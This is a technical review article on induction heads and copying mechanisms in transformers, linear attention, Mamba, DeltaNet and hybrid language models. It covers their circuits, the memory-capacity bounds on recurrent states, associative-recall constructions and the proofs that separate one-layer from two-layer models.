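# Induction and Copying Mechanisms in State-Space, Linear-Attention and Hybrid Language Models

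## Induction heads, and the layers that replace softmax attention

Language models produce text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. They do this partly by copying. When a surname, a program variable or a line from a quoted document recurs, the earlier occurrence is often the best guide to what comes next. Transformers, the architecture behind most large language models, handle such repetition with small circuits. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues described these circuits in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) and named them induction heads.

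An induction head relies on softmax attention, the layer type that defines a transformer. Softmax attention keeps a record of every earlier token, so its memory grows with the length of the text, and training compute grows with the square of that length. Researchers have therefore developed layers that store the past in a fixed-size memory, including linear attention, the state-space model Mamba, and DeltaNet. Models that use these layers can also continue repeated text, some better than others, but how they do it is less obvious. The layers keep no list of past tokens to search, so they cannot contain an induction head in the original sense, and researchers have had to find out what, if anything, replaces it.

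### Softmax attention

A transformer holds one vector for each token position, and every layer adds something to that vector. Most of the machinery in a layer works on each position separately. Attention heads are the parts that move information between positions. From the vector $x_t$ at position $t$, a head computes a query $q_t$, a key $k_t$ and a value $v_t$, each by multiplying $x_t$ with a learned matrix. Its output at position $t$ is

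$$o_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \frac{\exp(k_i^\top q_t)}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}\exp(k_j^\top q_t)}\, v_i .$$

The dot product $k_i^\top q_t$ measures how well the key at an earlier position $i$ matches the current query. The softmax exponentiates these dot products, which amplifies the differences between them, and then normalizes the results so that the weights sum to one. If one key matches clearly better than the rest, its value makes up nearly the whole output. The head's attention map is the grid of all these weights, with a row for each position that receives information and a column for each position that supplies it. A layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own matrices.

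Elhage and colleagues stress that an attention head does two separable things. Its queries and keys determine which positions it draws on, and its values determine what it retrieves from them. The induction circuit depends on this separation, which lets a head select a position because of one piece of information stored there and copy a different piece.

### The induction circuit

Suppose a text contains "Harry Potter" and, some pages later, "Harry" again, where each name is one token. The model should predict "Potter" next.

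A single attention layer has no general way to find the token that followed an earlier "Harry". The score between the second "Harry" and the earlier "Potter" depends only on the vectors at those two positions, and the vector for "Potter" doesn't contain the information that "Harry" came before it. A one-layer model can instead use statistics from training. If "Potter" often follows "Harry", a head can attend from "Harry" to any "Potter" in the text and raise its probability. Elhage and colleagues found that one-layer models devote much of their capacity to this kind of copying. It fails for pairs of tokens that did not appear in training.

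Two layers make a general rule possible. In the first layer, a previous-token head at the position of "Potter" attends to the token before it, "Harry", and adds information about that token to the vector at "Potter". In a later layer, the key at "Potter" therefore encodes "preceded by Harry". The induction head at the second "Harry" forms a query that matches this key, so the position of "Potter" gets most of the attention weight. The value at that position still carries "Potter", which the head copies into the prediction. The rule works for any two tokens because it depends only on their order in the current text.

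*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of at least one other way to get the same behaviour, in GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. A head in an earlier layer, acting at the second "Harry", attends to the first "Harry" and copies its position in the text. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there. This method needs explicit position information in the vectors passed between layers, which many transformers don't have.

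The evidence for the first circuit is strong for small models. Elhage and colleagues identified it from the weights of a two-layer transformer without MLPs, the feed-forward blocks that hold about two thirds of an ordinary transformer's parameters. They also gave the model a string of random tokens repeated three times, where knowing which words go together is useless, and the induction heads still attended to the token after the earlier occurrence. Olsson and colleagues then followed 34 transformers, the largest with 13 billion parameters, through training. Induction heads formed abruptly early on, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Over the same period the models became much better at using context, and the drop in prediction loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text rose from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4. In small attention-only models, switching off the induction heads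 removed almost all of this benefit. The researchers had no such ablations for the large models, so the evidence that induction heads account for most of what those models gain from context is correlational, and the paper rates it as weaker.

The second paper also redefined the term. Because the weights of large models are hard to read, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on repeated random tokens. When a token recurs, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and raises the probability of that token coming next. A head can pass this test using a previous-token head, the position trick in GPT-2, or a mechanism nobody has described.

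### Linear attention: the past as one matrix

During generation, a transformer stores the key and value of every token so far. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe attention as both effective and inefficient because it does not compress the context at all. The layers in this part of the section are all recurrent and compress the context into a fixed-size state, which each new token updates.

Linear attention is the simplest of them. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Parallelizing Linear Transformers with the Delta Rule over Sequence Length*, derive it from the softmax formula by replacing $\exp(k_i^\top q_t)$ with a plain product $\phi(k_i)^\top\phi(q_t)$, where $\phi$ is some fixed transformation of the vectors. The query then no longer sits inside an exponential, and one can pull it out of the sum. What remains inside depends only on past keys and values, so the layer can add it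 up as it goes. Recent versions also drop the denominator, which can make the computation numerically unstable, and often use no transformation $\phi$. The result is

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t .$$

Here $S_t$ is the state, a matrix with one row for each entry of the value and one column for each entry of the key. The outer product $v_t k_t^\top$ is the matrix formed by multiplying every entry of the value by every entry of the key. It stores the value "under" the key in the sense that multiplying it by a vector $q$ returns $v_t$ scaled by the match $k_t^\top q$.

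Suppose the layer has stored "Potter" under a key for "Harry" and "Weasley" under a key for "Ron", and that keys have length one. Querying with the "Harry" key returns the "Potter" value plus the "Weasley" value scaled by the overlap between the two keys. If the keys are at right angles, the overlap is zero and retrieval is exact. If the overlap is 0.3, the result includes 0.3 times the "Weasley" value. Softmax attention can suppress such a weak match because the exponential magnifies the difference between the match scores and the weights must sum to one. Linear attention does not constrain its weights this way. A space of $d$ dimensions also has only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, so if the layer stores more than $d$ distinct keys, some pairs must interfere. This is one reason to expect limits on what these layers can copy.

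### Mamba and Mamba-2: a state that fades

State-space models reached a similar form from another direction, the mathematics of dynamical systems. Such a layer treats each entry of the input vector, or channel, as a separate signal. For one channel, with input $x_t$ (a single number) and output $y_t$, the rule is

$$h_t = \bar{A}_t h_{t-1} + \bar{B}_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t^\top h_t .$$

The state $h_t$ is a list of $N$ numbers. $\bar{A}_t$ controls how much of each number carries over from the previous step, $\bar{B}_t$ controls how the new input is added to them, and $C_t$ controls how the layer computes its output from them. In S4, an earlier model of this family, all three are the same at every position. A past token's influence then depends only on its distance, so the layer cannot favor "Harry" over another token at the same distance.

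Gu and Dao changed this in Mamba by computing $B_t$, $C_t$ and a step size $\Delta_t$ from the current input. The step size acts on both of the first two terms in the rule. It controls decay through $\bar{A}_t = \exp(\Delta_t A)$, where $A$ is a learned matrix with negative entries on its diagonal, and it scales the new input as well. A large step clears the state and takes in the current token, and a small one leaves the state alone and skips the token. In the simplest case, with one number of state and fixed $A$ and $B$, the rule becomes a gate,

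$$h_t = (1-g_t)\,h_{t-1} + g_t x_t ,$$

where $g_t$ lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current input. A model can learn to keep $g_t$ near zero for filler and so hold on to an important token across a long stretch of text.

In Mamba-2, which Dao and Gu (2024), in *Transformers are SSMs*, introduced, the decay shrinks to a single number $\alpha_t$ per head, and a head covers a block of channels, typically 64 or 128, that share it. Stacking the channels turns the state into a matrix. Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, write the rule in the notation of linear attention:

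$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t .$$

The state-space input $x_t$ corresponds to the value, $B_t$ to the key and $C_t$ to the query. Apart from details of parameterisation, Mamba-2 is therefore linear attention with input-dependent decay. The decay makes room for new key-value pairs, but the layer cannot weaken one stored pair without weakening all of them by the same factor.

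### DeltaNet: a state that overwrites

The delta rule makes forgetting selective. Before DeltaNet writes a new value under the key $k_t$, it reads what the state already holds there, $v_t^{\text{old}} = S_{t-1}k_t$. It removes that old value and writes a blend of old and new in its place, in proportions set by a writing strength $\beta_t$ between 0 and 1 that the layer computes from the input. Collecting terms gives

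$$S_t = S_{t-1}\left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top\right) + \beta_t v_t k_t^\top ,$$

with $I$ the identity matrix. At $\beta_t = 1$ and with keys of length one, the new value replaces the old one completely. At $\beta_t = 0$ nothing changes. Pairs whose keys are at right angles to $k_t$ stay as they were in either case. If a text first pairs "Harry" with "Potter" and later with "Styles", linear attention returns the sum of the two surnames, whereas DeltaNet can return the later one alone.

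The delta rule update can also be read as learning. Yang and colleagues show that it equals one step of gradient descent on the squared error $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert S k_t - v_t\rVert^2$, which adjusts the layer's state so that the key $k_t$ will retrieve $v_t$ more accurately next time. The correction shrinks as the error shrinks, whereas linear attention writes the same amount whether or not the state already holds the right answer. *Preconditioned DeltaNet* (2026), which introduces a more recent variant, describes the delta rule as linear attention that writes the difference $v_t - S_{t-1}k_t$ in place of $v_t$.

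DeltaNet's updates are precise, but they revise one key at a time and so cannot quickly clear a state full of stale material. *Gated Delta Networks* introduces Gated DeltaNet, which also multiplies the old state by a decay $\alpha_t$, and tests models with 1.3 billion parameters. When a passkey lay in 8,000 tokens of repetitive filler, DeltaNet retrieved it 98.8% of the time and Mamba-2 30.4%, as expected if decay had erased the passkey from Mamba-2's state. When the target was a number in 4,000 tokens of ordinary prose, which fills the state with other material, DeltaNet scored 18.6% and Mamba-2 56.2%. Gated DeltaNet scored above 90% on both tests.

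### The short convolution

All of these rules store each position's value under that same position's key. Applied directly to "Harry Potter", they store "Potter" under "Potter", so a later "Harry" does not retrieve it. Induction requires "Potter" to be stored under "Harry", a pairing that the previous-token head provides in a transformer.

Mamba and several of its relatives contain a much cheaper device that could serve the same purpose. A short convolution replaces the vector at each position with a learned mixture of the last few vectors, usually two to four:

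$$\tilde{x}_t = w_0 \odot x_t + w_1 \odot x_{t-1} + \dots$$

The symbol $\odot$ means channel-by-channel multiplication. After training, the weights $w_0, w_1, \dots$ are the same at every position and for every text. In Mamba, the convolution comes immediately before the state-space layer, which computes $B_t$, $C_t$ and $\Delta_t$ from the convolution's output.

Because each channel has its own weights, some channels can carry the current token and others the previous one. If the keys use the previous-token channels and the values use the current-token channels, then at "Potter" the layer stores the value for "Potter" in its state under the key for "Harry". At the second "Harry", a query built from the current token retrieves the value for "Potter", so one layer does what would otherwise take two.

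An experiment on transformers by Olsson and colleagues makes it plausible that a short convolution could perform the previous-token step of an induction head. They let each head blend the key at every position with the key at the position before, in a learned proportion. One-layer transformers do not normally form induction heads, but with blended keys they showed the same jump in their use of context as deeper models. Interventions on small recurrent models have since found that a short convolution can perform this step.

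### Hybrid models

A hybrid model combines recurrent layers with softmax-attention layers, which may cover the whole text (global attention) or only a sliding window of recent tokens. Yang and colleagues built two hybrids from DeltaNet, one with sliding-window attention in every other layer and one with only two global attention layers. Both outperformed their transformer baselines.

A few attention layers can improve a Mamba-2 model's predictions. Dao and Gu trained 48-layer models of 350 million parameters with different numbers of attention layers and compared their perplexity, a measure of prediction error on which lower is better. Pure Mamba-2 scored 8.60 and a standard transformer 8.68. Using one attention layer among the 48 lowered perplexity to 8.38, and using six gave the best result, 8.26. With 24, it rose to 8.50. Dao and Gu suggest that the recurrent layers do the general processing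 while the attention layers retrieve information from the context, so the model does not have to compress the whole context into its state. The scores are consistent with this explanation but do not test it, since average error could fall for many reasons besides retrieval.

### A recurrent layer as a map between positions

Research on induction heads leans heavily on attention maps, and a recurrent layer appears to have none, since it never compares one position with another. The map is implicit all the same. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, obtain it by unrolling the recurrence. The state at position $t$ is a sum of contributions from all positions up to $t$, each shrunk by every decay factor since it entered. Reading the state with $C_t$ therefore gives

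$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} \left( C_t^\top \bar{A}_t \bar{A}_{t-1}\cdots \bar{A}_{i+1}\bar{B}_i \right) x_i .$$

The bracket is a single number, the weight of position $i$ in the output at position $t$. Arranged in a grid, these numbers form a matrix of the same shape as an attention map. Dao and Gu prove in general that stepping through the recurrence and multiplying by the matrix give the same outputs. The same unrolling works for the other rules.

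| Layer | Weight of position $i$ in the output at position $t$ |
|---|---|
| Softmax attention | $\exp(k_i^\top q_t)$, divided by the sum of such terms over all positions up to $t$ |
| Linear attention | $k_i^\top q_t$ |
| Mamba-2 | $\alpha_{i+1}\cdots\alpha_t \; k_i^\top q_t$ |
| DeltaNet | $\beta_i\, k_i^\top (I-\beta_{i+1}k_{i+1}k_{i+1}^\top)\cdots(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\, q_t$ |

This works because each layer's new state is a linear function of its old one. Older recurrent networks such as LSTMs apply a nonlinear function to the state at every step, and the blog post *State Space Duality (Mamba-2) Part II* points out that they have no such matrix.

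The matrix view lets researchers speak of heads in Mamba, though the word has a somewhat different meaning there. Dao and Gu describe a head as a set of channels that share one matrix. In Mamba-2, a head has 64 or 128 channels, much as in a transformer. In the original Mamba, each channel is its own head, so a layer has hundreds or thousands of heads. Mamba's heads are also less independent than a transformer's, because all the channels in a layer share $B_t$ and $C_t$, the counterparts of keys and queries. Their matrices differ only through the decay and the step size.

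The maps need careful interpretation because, without a softmax, the weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so a large entry cannot be read as a share of the total. Dao and Gu also show that any block of the matrix on or below the diagonal has rank at most $N$, the size of the state, while a softmax map has no such limit. The map also covers only the recurrent step. In Mamba, the inputs $x_i$ have already passed through the short convolution, so a strong weight on the position of "Potter" may also reflect information about "Harry". Similarly, the map of a transformer's induction head shows it attending directly to "Potter" but does not show the previous-token head that made this possible.

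### What would count as an induction mechanism

To ask whether Mamba "has induction heads" is to ask several things at once, and they call for different evidence.

A benchmark can show whether a model can copy at all. Gu and Dao tested Mamba on a synthetic task called "Induction Heads", in which the model must recall what followed an earlier token, and Mamba solved it. Despite the task's name, the result concerns only behaviour, because any internal method that gave the right answers would produce the same result.

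In an induction circuit, which copies in two steps, an earlier layer stores information about "Harry" at the position of "Potter" before the second "Harry" appears. In direct retrieval, a single layer finds the value at the query position, and no earlier layer has stored the key alongside it. Because both mechanisms can produce perfect scores, researchers tell them apart by transplanting activations. They take the internal vector at "Potter" from a run on a different text, put it into the current run, and check whether the answer changes as the two-step account predicts.

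The remaining question is which component performs each step. An attention head, a short convolution or a recurrent layer might perform the previous-token step, and attention or a recurrent state might perform the matching step. Ablation, which switches a component off, is the usual test, but it can mislead if another component compensates or if the ablated component also did something else the task needs. In a hybrid, if copying collapses when the attention layers are off, those layers are necessary, but the recurrent layers below them may still have produced the keys that the attention heads match.

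## What a fixed-size state can copy: proofs and constructions

After a recurrent model has read a text, its state holds all the information from that text that it can still use. A fixed-size state can take only a limited number of values, and this alone limits the length of the strings the model can copy.

### The counting argument

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves the limit for any model with a finite set $\mathcal{S}$ of possible states, a rule that computes the next state from the current state and the next token, and a rule that computes an output token from the state. The rules can be arbitrarily complex and use any number of parameters. Mamba, linear attention, DeltaNet and older recurrent networks all fit this description. Models with many recurrent layers also fit, because *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (Cooper,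 Diakonikolas and colleagues, 2026) shows that a stack of recurrent layers behaves like a single layer whose state combines the states of all the layers. The size of the combined state in bits is the sum of the layers' state sizes.

In the copy task, the model reads a string of $L$ random tokens from an alphabet of $D$, then a marker, and has to write the whole string out again. There are $D^L$ possible strings. Once the model has read the marker, it works from its state alone. It always writes the most probable token, so the state determines the entire answer. Two strings that lead to the same state get the same answer, which is wrong for at least one of them. A model with $|\mathcal{S}|$ states can therefore copy at most $|\mathcal{S}|$ strings, and its error rate on random strings satisfies

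$$\text{error} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{D^L}.$$

For example, a two-letter alphabet gives eight strings of length three, but a two-bit state has only four configurations, so the model fails on at least half of the strings. In general, a model that correctly copies at least half of all strings of length $L$ over an alphabet of $D$ letters needs a state of at least $L\log_2 D - 1$ bits, so its memory has to grow in proportion to the length of the string.

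The bound applies to exact copies of random strings. Ordinary text is more predictable and takes fewer bits per token, so the same state could in principle hold a longer stretch of it.

### How two attention layers copy

The same bound applies to transformers, which meet it by storing a key and a value for every token, so their memory grows with the text. Their number of parameters can still stay small. Jelassi and colleagues construct a two-layer transformer of width $O(n \log D)$ that copies strings of up to $D^n$ tokens, where $n$ is the number of tokens it matches at a time. It makes mistakes only when some run of $n$ tokens occurs twice in the string.

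The first layer collects the recent tokens at each position. Its heads average over windows of different lengths, and subtracting scaled averages isolates single tokens. For example, three times the average of the last three tokens minus twice the average of the last two gives the token two positions back. Each position then has a value (its own token), a key (the $n$ tokens before it) and a query (the $n$ most recent tokens, including its own).

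In the second layer, a single head without positional encoding compares the current query with all earlier keys. Suppose $n$ is 3, the string contains "q r s t", and the model has just written "q r s" in its copy. The query "q r s" matches the key at the position of "t", and the head outputs "t". The first $n$ tokens of the copy have fewer than $n$ copied tokens before them, so the construction marks their positions separately.

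With $n = 1$, this is essentially the induction circuit. The first layer acts as a previous-token head and the second as an induction head. A larger $n$ amounts to having several previous-token heads, each attending a different number of tokens back. This helps when single tokens recur too often to identify the model's position in the string.

The keys can be short because the softmax can separate scores that are close together. The correct key scores $n$, and every other key scores at most $n - 1/d$, where $d$ is the length of one token's vector, roughly $\log_2 D$. The head can multiply all scores by a large factor before the exponential, which puts nearly all the weight on the correct position.

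In a random string of $L$ letters from an alphabet of $D$, the chance that any run of $n$ letters repeats is less than $L^2 D^{-n}$. With 26 letters and a string of 300 letters, the bound is 20% for four-letter runs and 0.8% for five-letter runs. Each additional letter in the run allows a string about five times as long with the same bound. In a test on strings with repeated runs, a transformer trained to copy behaved much like an algorithm that matches five-letter runs.

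### The ceiling for real models

The counting argument limits the length of a random string, in tokens, to the number of bits in the state divided by $\log_2 D$, the number of bits that specify one random token. Jelassi and colleagues trained a 24-layer Mamba model with a width of 1,024 and 32 state numbers per channel. Mamba doubles the width inside each layer, to 2,048 channels.

*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (2024) describes a much larger model, a Mamba-2 with 8 billion parameters, 56 layers, 8,192 channels per layer and 128 state numbers per channel. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) uses a released version of this model and lists the same configuration, with a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens. The calculation below assumes 16 bits per number and ignores the small buffer that holds the short convolution's last few inputs.

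| | Mamba for letter strings | Mamba-2, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layers × channels × state size | 24 × 2,048 × 32 | 56 × 8,192 × 128 |
| Numbers in the state | 1.57 million | 58.7 million |
| Bits in the state | 25.2 million | 940 million |
| Bits per random token | 4.70 | 17.97 |
| Longest string the bound allows | 5.4 million letters | 52 million tokens |

Both models copy far shorter strings than their bounds allow. After training on strings of up to 50 letters, the small one failed on strings only slightly longer, at roughly a hundred-thousandth of the length its bound allows. Imprecise arithmetic cannot explain the gap, because even one usable bit per number in the state would be enough for 335,000 letters. The researchers also tried state sizes from 16 to 256, and 32 worked best, so enlarging the state beyond that did not help.

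For the large models, Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs are not Transformers (Yet)*, cite a test from the empirical study in which pretrained Mamba and Mamba-2 models looked up numbers in a phone book. Even with only 1,000 tokens of context, which contain at most 18,000 bits, these models did much worse than comparable transformers.

The theorem doesn't explain why these models fail where they do. It allows any update rule, while real layers use a few simple ones, and it leaves out training, which benchmark results suggest is the greater obstacle. It also sets the same limit for any two architectures with equal state sizes, so it can't explain the differences between Mamba-2 and DeltaNet.

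The transformer in the same empirical study has 32 layers of width 4,096 and stores a key and a value in each, which makes 262,144 numbers per token. The entire Mamba-2 state contains as many numbers as the transformer stores for 224 tokens. (*Stuffed Mamba* (2024) compares single layers and gets 128 tokens. The figure for whole models is higher because the Mamba-2 model has nearly twice as many layers.) The transformer uses about four million bits to store a token that 18 bits could identify. This is wasteful, but it gives each token its own entry, which a query can find by matching. To hold millions of tokens, a recurrent model would have to pack them into a dense code that its update rule could write and read.

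### Interference in one memory matrix

The update rules of real layers put a much lower limit on exact recall. Linear attention needs mutually orthogonal keys to recall every value exactly, and at most $d_k$ keys with $d_k$ entries can be mutually orthogonal. In the large Mamba-2 model, that limit is 128 keys per head.

A small example shows what happens beyond that point. Each key has two entries, and each value is a single number, +1 for "yes" or −1 for "no", so the state is a row of two numbers. Storing +1 under the key (1, 0) and +1 under (0, 1) produces the state (1, 1), which returns +1 for both keys. The third pair has the value −1 and the key (0.6, 0.8), which also has length one.

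Linear attention subtracts this key from the state, leaving (0.4, 0.2). DeltaNet at full writing strength first reads the state's output for the same key, which is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. To change that output to −1, it adds −2.4 times the key, and the state becomes (−0.44, −0.92).

| Key | Stored value | Linear attention returns | DeltaNet returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | +1 | 0.4 | −0.44 |
| (0, 1) | +1 | 0.2 | −0.92 |
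| (0.6, 0.8) | −1 | 0.4 | −1 |

Linear attention returns the wrong sign for the newest pair. DeltaNet returns the newest value exactly but gets both older ones wrong. No matrix can get all three signs right, because the third key is 0.6 times the first plus 0.8 times the second. The matrix's output for the third key is therefore the same weighted sum of its outputs for the first two, and it can't be negative, as required, when both of those are positive.

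*ATLAS* (2025) puts the general limit at $O(d_k)$ key-value pairs with linearly independent keys, meaning that no key is a weighted sum of the others. The delta rule does not raise this limit. *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) explains that once a DeltaNet state is full, new writes overwrite old ones along the directions their keys share.

*Integral DeltaNet* (2026) illustrates the trade-off with an example that stores the answers No, Yes and Yes under three two-dimensional keys. Linear attention returned No for all three keys because the first answer dominated. Mamba-2 recovered the two Yes answers through decay, and DeltaNet did so through overwriting, but both lost the No.

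The delta rule fixes the case in which a key returns with a new value, as with "Potter" and "Styles". It can also correct for overlapping keys if they are linearly independent and the text repeats the pairs. For example, suppose the text contains only two pairs, first key (1, 0) with value +1 and then key (0.6, 0.8) with value −1. After one pass, DeltaNet returns 0.04 for the first key and −1 for the second. A second pass raises the first answer to 0.65, and with more passes the state approaches (1, −2), which returns both values exactly. Ordinary text rarely repeats its pairs this way, and on a single reading the update favors the most recent pair.

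All this concerns exact values, but a language model only has to give the right token the highest score. If the values are long vectors, the interference from different key-value pairs points in different directions and partly cancels. A head can then retrieve values for more than $d_k$ keys, with occasional errors.

### Associative recall in a single Mamba layer

Upper limits leave open whether a real layer can perform recall at all. Huang, Sarabia and colleagues (2025) answer this question in *Understanding Input Selectivity in Mamba* by setting the weights of one-layer models by hand so that they solve multi-query associative recall (MQAR). In this benchmark, the model reads $\kappa$ key-value pairs, then the same keys in a new order among noise tokens, and has to return the value for each key.

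The solution for Mamba-2 is the simplest because its layer has separate short convolutions for keys, values and queries. Huang and colleagues set the key convolution to pass on the previous token and the other two to pass on the current one. The layer then stores each value under the token before it, as in the "Harry Potter" example, so one layer performs both steps of an induction circuit.

The original Mamba has only one convolution, and its output feeds everything that follows. Each position's vector therefore mixes two tokens, and the layer must distinguish their roles. In the construction, a key token has an entry of size 2 and a value token an entry of size 1. The convolution adds the previous vector to twice the current one, subtracts 1 and sets negative results to zero. This leaves a previous key with a weight of 1 and removes a previous value, so the layer can store each value in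 the state column for its key.

Even S4D, a simplified S4 whose state-space parameters don't depend on the input, can solve the task. Its convolution turns each key-value pair into a distinct code, and the state adds up these codes. The Mamba block's gate, which multiplies the layer's output by a function of the current token, performs the retrieval. It keeps the part of the state that belongs to the queried key and sets the rest to zero.

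| Layer | Embedding size | State numbers per channel | Part that selects the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D | $O(\kappa \log V)$ | 1 | Gate |
| Mamba | $O(\kappa + \log V)$ | $\kappa$ | Query into the state |
| Mamba-2 | $O(\log \kappa + \log V)$ | $\log \kappa$ | Query into the state |

Here $V$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. At fixed numerical precision, the state size for Mamba-2 can't be enough for large $\kappa$. After the last pair, the state has to determine the value of every key, which by the counting argument takes $\kappa \log_2 V$ bits. The state in the table grows only with the square of $\log \kappa$ when the vocabulary is fixed, so each number would have to hold more bits as $\kappa$ grows. The smaller size comes from using key vectors that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles, and their small overlaps add up when there are many keys.

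Huang and colleagues also trained models on 4 to 32 keys with a vocabulary of 128. The predicted embedding sizes separated the models that reached 100% accuracy from the rest reasonably well. This supports the constructions at small scale, but it hardly tests the logarithmic scaling for Mamba-2. They set the state size to $8 \ln \kappa$, which is larger than the number of keys $\kappa$ for up to 26 keys, so the state nearly always had room for a separate direction per key.

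The induction task is harder than MQAR because any token can be a key as well as a value, and only its latest occurrence counts. Huang and colleagues modify Mamba so that the step size, which controls forgetting, varies between columns of the state instead of between channels. The layer can then clear the outdated entry for one token without changing the others. With an embedding of size $2V$ and a state of $V$ numbers per channel, a single modified layer solves the task for texts of any length. In training, the modified Mamba did as well as standard Mamba or better at every size they tried.

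The memory needed for induction doesn't depend on the length of the text, because the layer has to store only the token that most recently followed each token in the vocabulary. For a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, that takes about $V \log_2 V$ bits. Copying a random string of $L$ tokens requires storing all of them in order, so the memory needed grows with $L$.

### Why one attention layer fails at the same task

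A single softmax-attention layer can't do what the modified Mamba layer does, unless it is very large. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, prove that the number of heads $h$, the embedding width $m$ and the bits of precision $p$ must satisfy

$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n)$$

for texts of length $n$, which means that the product has to grow at least in proportion to the length. Two layers can solve the task with a constant number of heads, constant width and about $\log n$ bits of precision, as long as the alphabet has no more than $n$ symbols.

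In the proof, Alice has a string of $k$ bits and Bob has a position in that string. Alice sends Bob one message without knowing his position, and Bob must work out the bit at that position from the message. The message must contain at least $k$ bits, because Bob might need any bit of the string.

Sanford and colleagues turn this game into an induction problem. Bob places a question mark just before the one of Alice's bits that he wants and a zero before each of the others. The text ends with another question mark. A model that solves the induction task returns the bit after the earlier question mark, which is Bob's answer.

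In a one-layer transformer, the final position receives a weighted average of vectors from the whole text. Each vector depends only on its own token and position, so Alice can compute the total contribution of her bits without knowing where Bob put his question mark. She sends him this total for each head, using about $hmp$ bits, and he completes the calculation. The message must contain at least $k$ bits, so $hmp$ has to grow with the length of the text.

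Alice's calculation works only because no position contains information about its neighbour. With a short convolution before the attention layer, the key for each of her bits would depend on Bob's symbol next to it, and she could no longer compute the sum alone. So the result doesn't conflict with the one-layer Mamba construction, or with the experiment in which Olsson and colleagues got induction heads in one-layer transformers by blending neighbouring keys. The alphabet in the proof has only three symbols, so a recurrent model would need to store only three successors.

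The result also depends on counting width and precision. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) points out that bounds of this type do not rule out that a given number of heads could succeed with enough width or precision. The method does not carry over to deeper models either. *Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) proves that no comparably short message would let Bob compute the output of every two-layer transformer.

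### Chain of thought does not recover lost tokens

Wen and colleagues prove that limited memory often prevents a recurrent model from retrieving even a single token, let alone copying a whole string. They consider four tasks on a text of $n$ tokens: returning the token at a given position, returning the token after a given one (associative recall), returning the token after a given run of tokens, and deciding whether a token occurs more than a given number of times. A recurrent model whose memory grows more slowly than $n$ fails at all four once the text is long enough, while transformers of constant size can solve them.

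The argument with Alice and Bob explains this too. Alice runs the model on the text and sends Bob the state, and Bob then enters the query. Because he could ask about any position, the state has to contain the whole text. In this version of associative recall, the vocabulary and the number of possible keys grow with $n$. With a fixed vocabulary, a fixed-size state can be enough, as in the construction for the induction task.

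These results also hold when a model uses chain of thought, writing out intermediate steps before it answers. Bob can generate the entire chain from the state he received, so a chain of any length adds no information about the text beyond what the state kept.

The position of the query matters much more. If the query comes before the text, a recurrent model can store it and check for a match as it processes the text. Jelassi and colleagues' Mamba models did well on that version of the task.

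Chain of thought does help with other problems. Under an assumption from complexity theory, Wen and colleagues prove that it lets constant-size recurrent models solve a problem they could not solve otherwise. Chain of thought gives these models more steps of computation, but no larger memory of the input. Some reasoning problems require a larger memory even though they don't look like retrieval. One example is deciding whether a graph, given as a list of edges, is a tree. A recurrent model with too little memory cannot solve this problem with any chain of thought, while a constant-size transformer can solve it with a chain whose length is proportional to the number of vertices.

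Adding one softmax-attention layer after the recurrent layers is enough to overcome this limitation. Wen and colleagues construct constant-size hybrids of this kind that solve all four retrieval tasks without chain of thought. With chain of thought, they can also perform any polynomial-time computation. This is consistent with the counting argument because the attention layer adds a memory that grows with the text.

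The recurrent and attention layers divide the work much as the parts of an induction circuit do. Sanford and colleagues' bound implies that a small attention layer can't perform associative recall by itself, so the recurrent layers have to prepare its input. They can do this by adding the previous token to each position, which requires only a small state.

Wen and colleagues also tested a 1.3-billion-parameter transformer, a Mamba model and a hybrid on questions about several Wikipedia paragraphs. They chose 350 questions that all three models answered correctly when they saw only the two relevant paragraphs, and then added as many as six others. With the paragraphs in random order, Mamba's accuracy fell the most, and the hybrid did significantly better than Mamba with only four attention layers. When the relevant paragraphs always came last, the accuracy of all three models held steady,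 so longer input alone did not cause the drop.

### How far a few attention layers go

Cooper and colleagues show that a hybrid can be much smaller than a model of either pure type. In their version of selective copying, the text contains number tokens, and the last one specifies how many positions back the model has to look. If the numbers go up to $N$, a purely recurrent model needs a state proportional to $N$, because any of the last $N$ tokens might be the answer. A transformer with sliding windows needs windows that together cover a fixed share of the text, because the last number may be far back. In a two-layer hybrid, a Mamba layer carries the latest number forward, and an attention layer with a window of about $N$ tokens uses it to find the answer.

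When Cooper and colleagues trained such models, hybrids with the Mamba layer first solved the task perfectly with about 2,000 parameters, while pure models with six times as many parameters reached about 90%. Hybrids with the attention layer first did no better than the pure models.

Recurrent layers can also contribute abilities that attention lacks. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that models combining attention with Gated DeltaNet can solve certain problems related to evaluating code that neither layer type can solve alone. Transformers can't reliably track a quantity that changes step by step, and recurrent layers run short of memory for recall. One Gated DeltaNet layer in the paper's 7-billion-parameter model stores 0.55 million numbers regardless of the text's length, whereas an attention layer with 32 heads stores 268 million for a text of 32,000 tokens.

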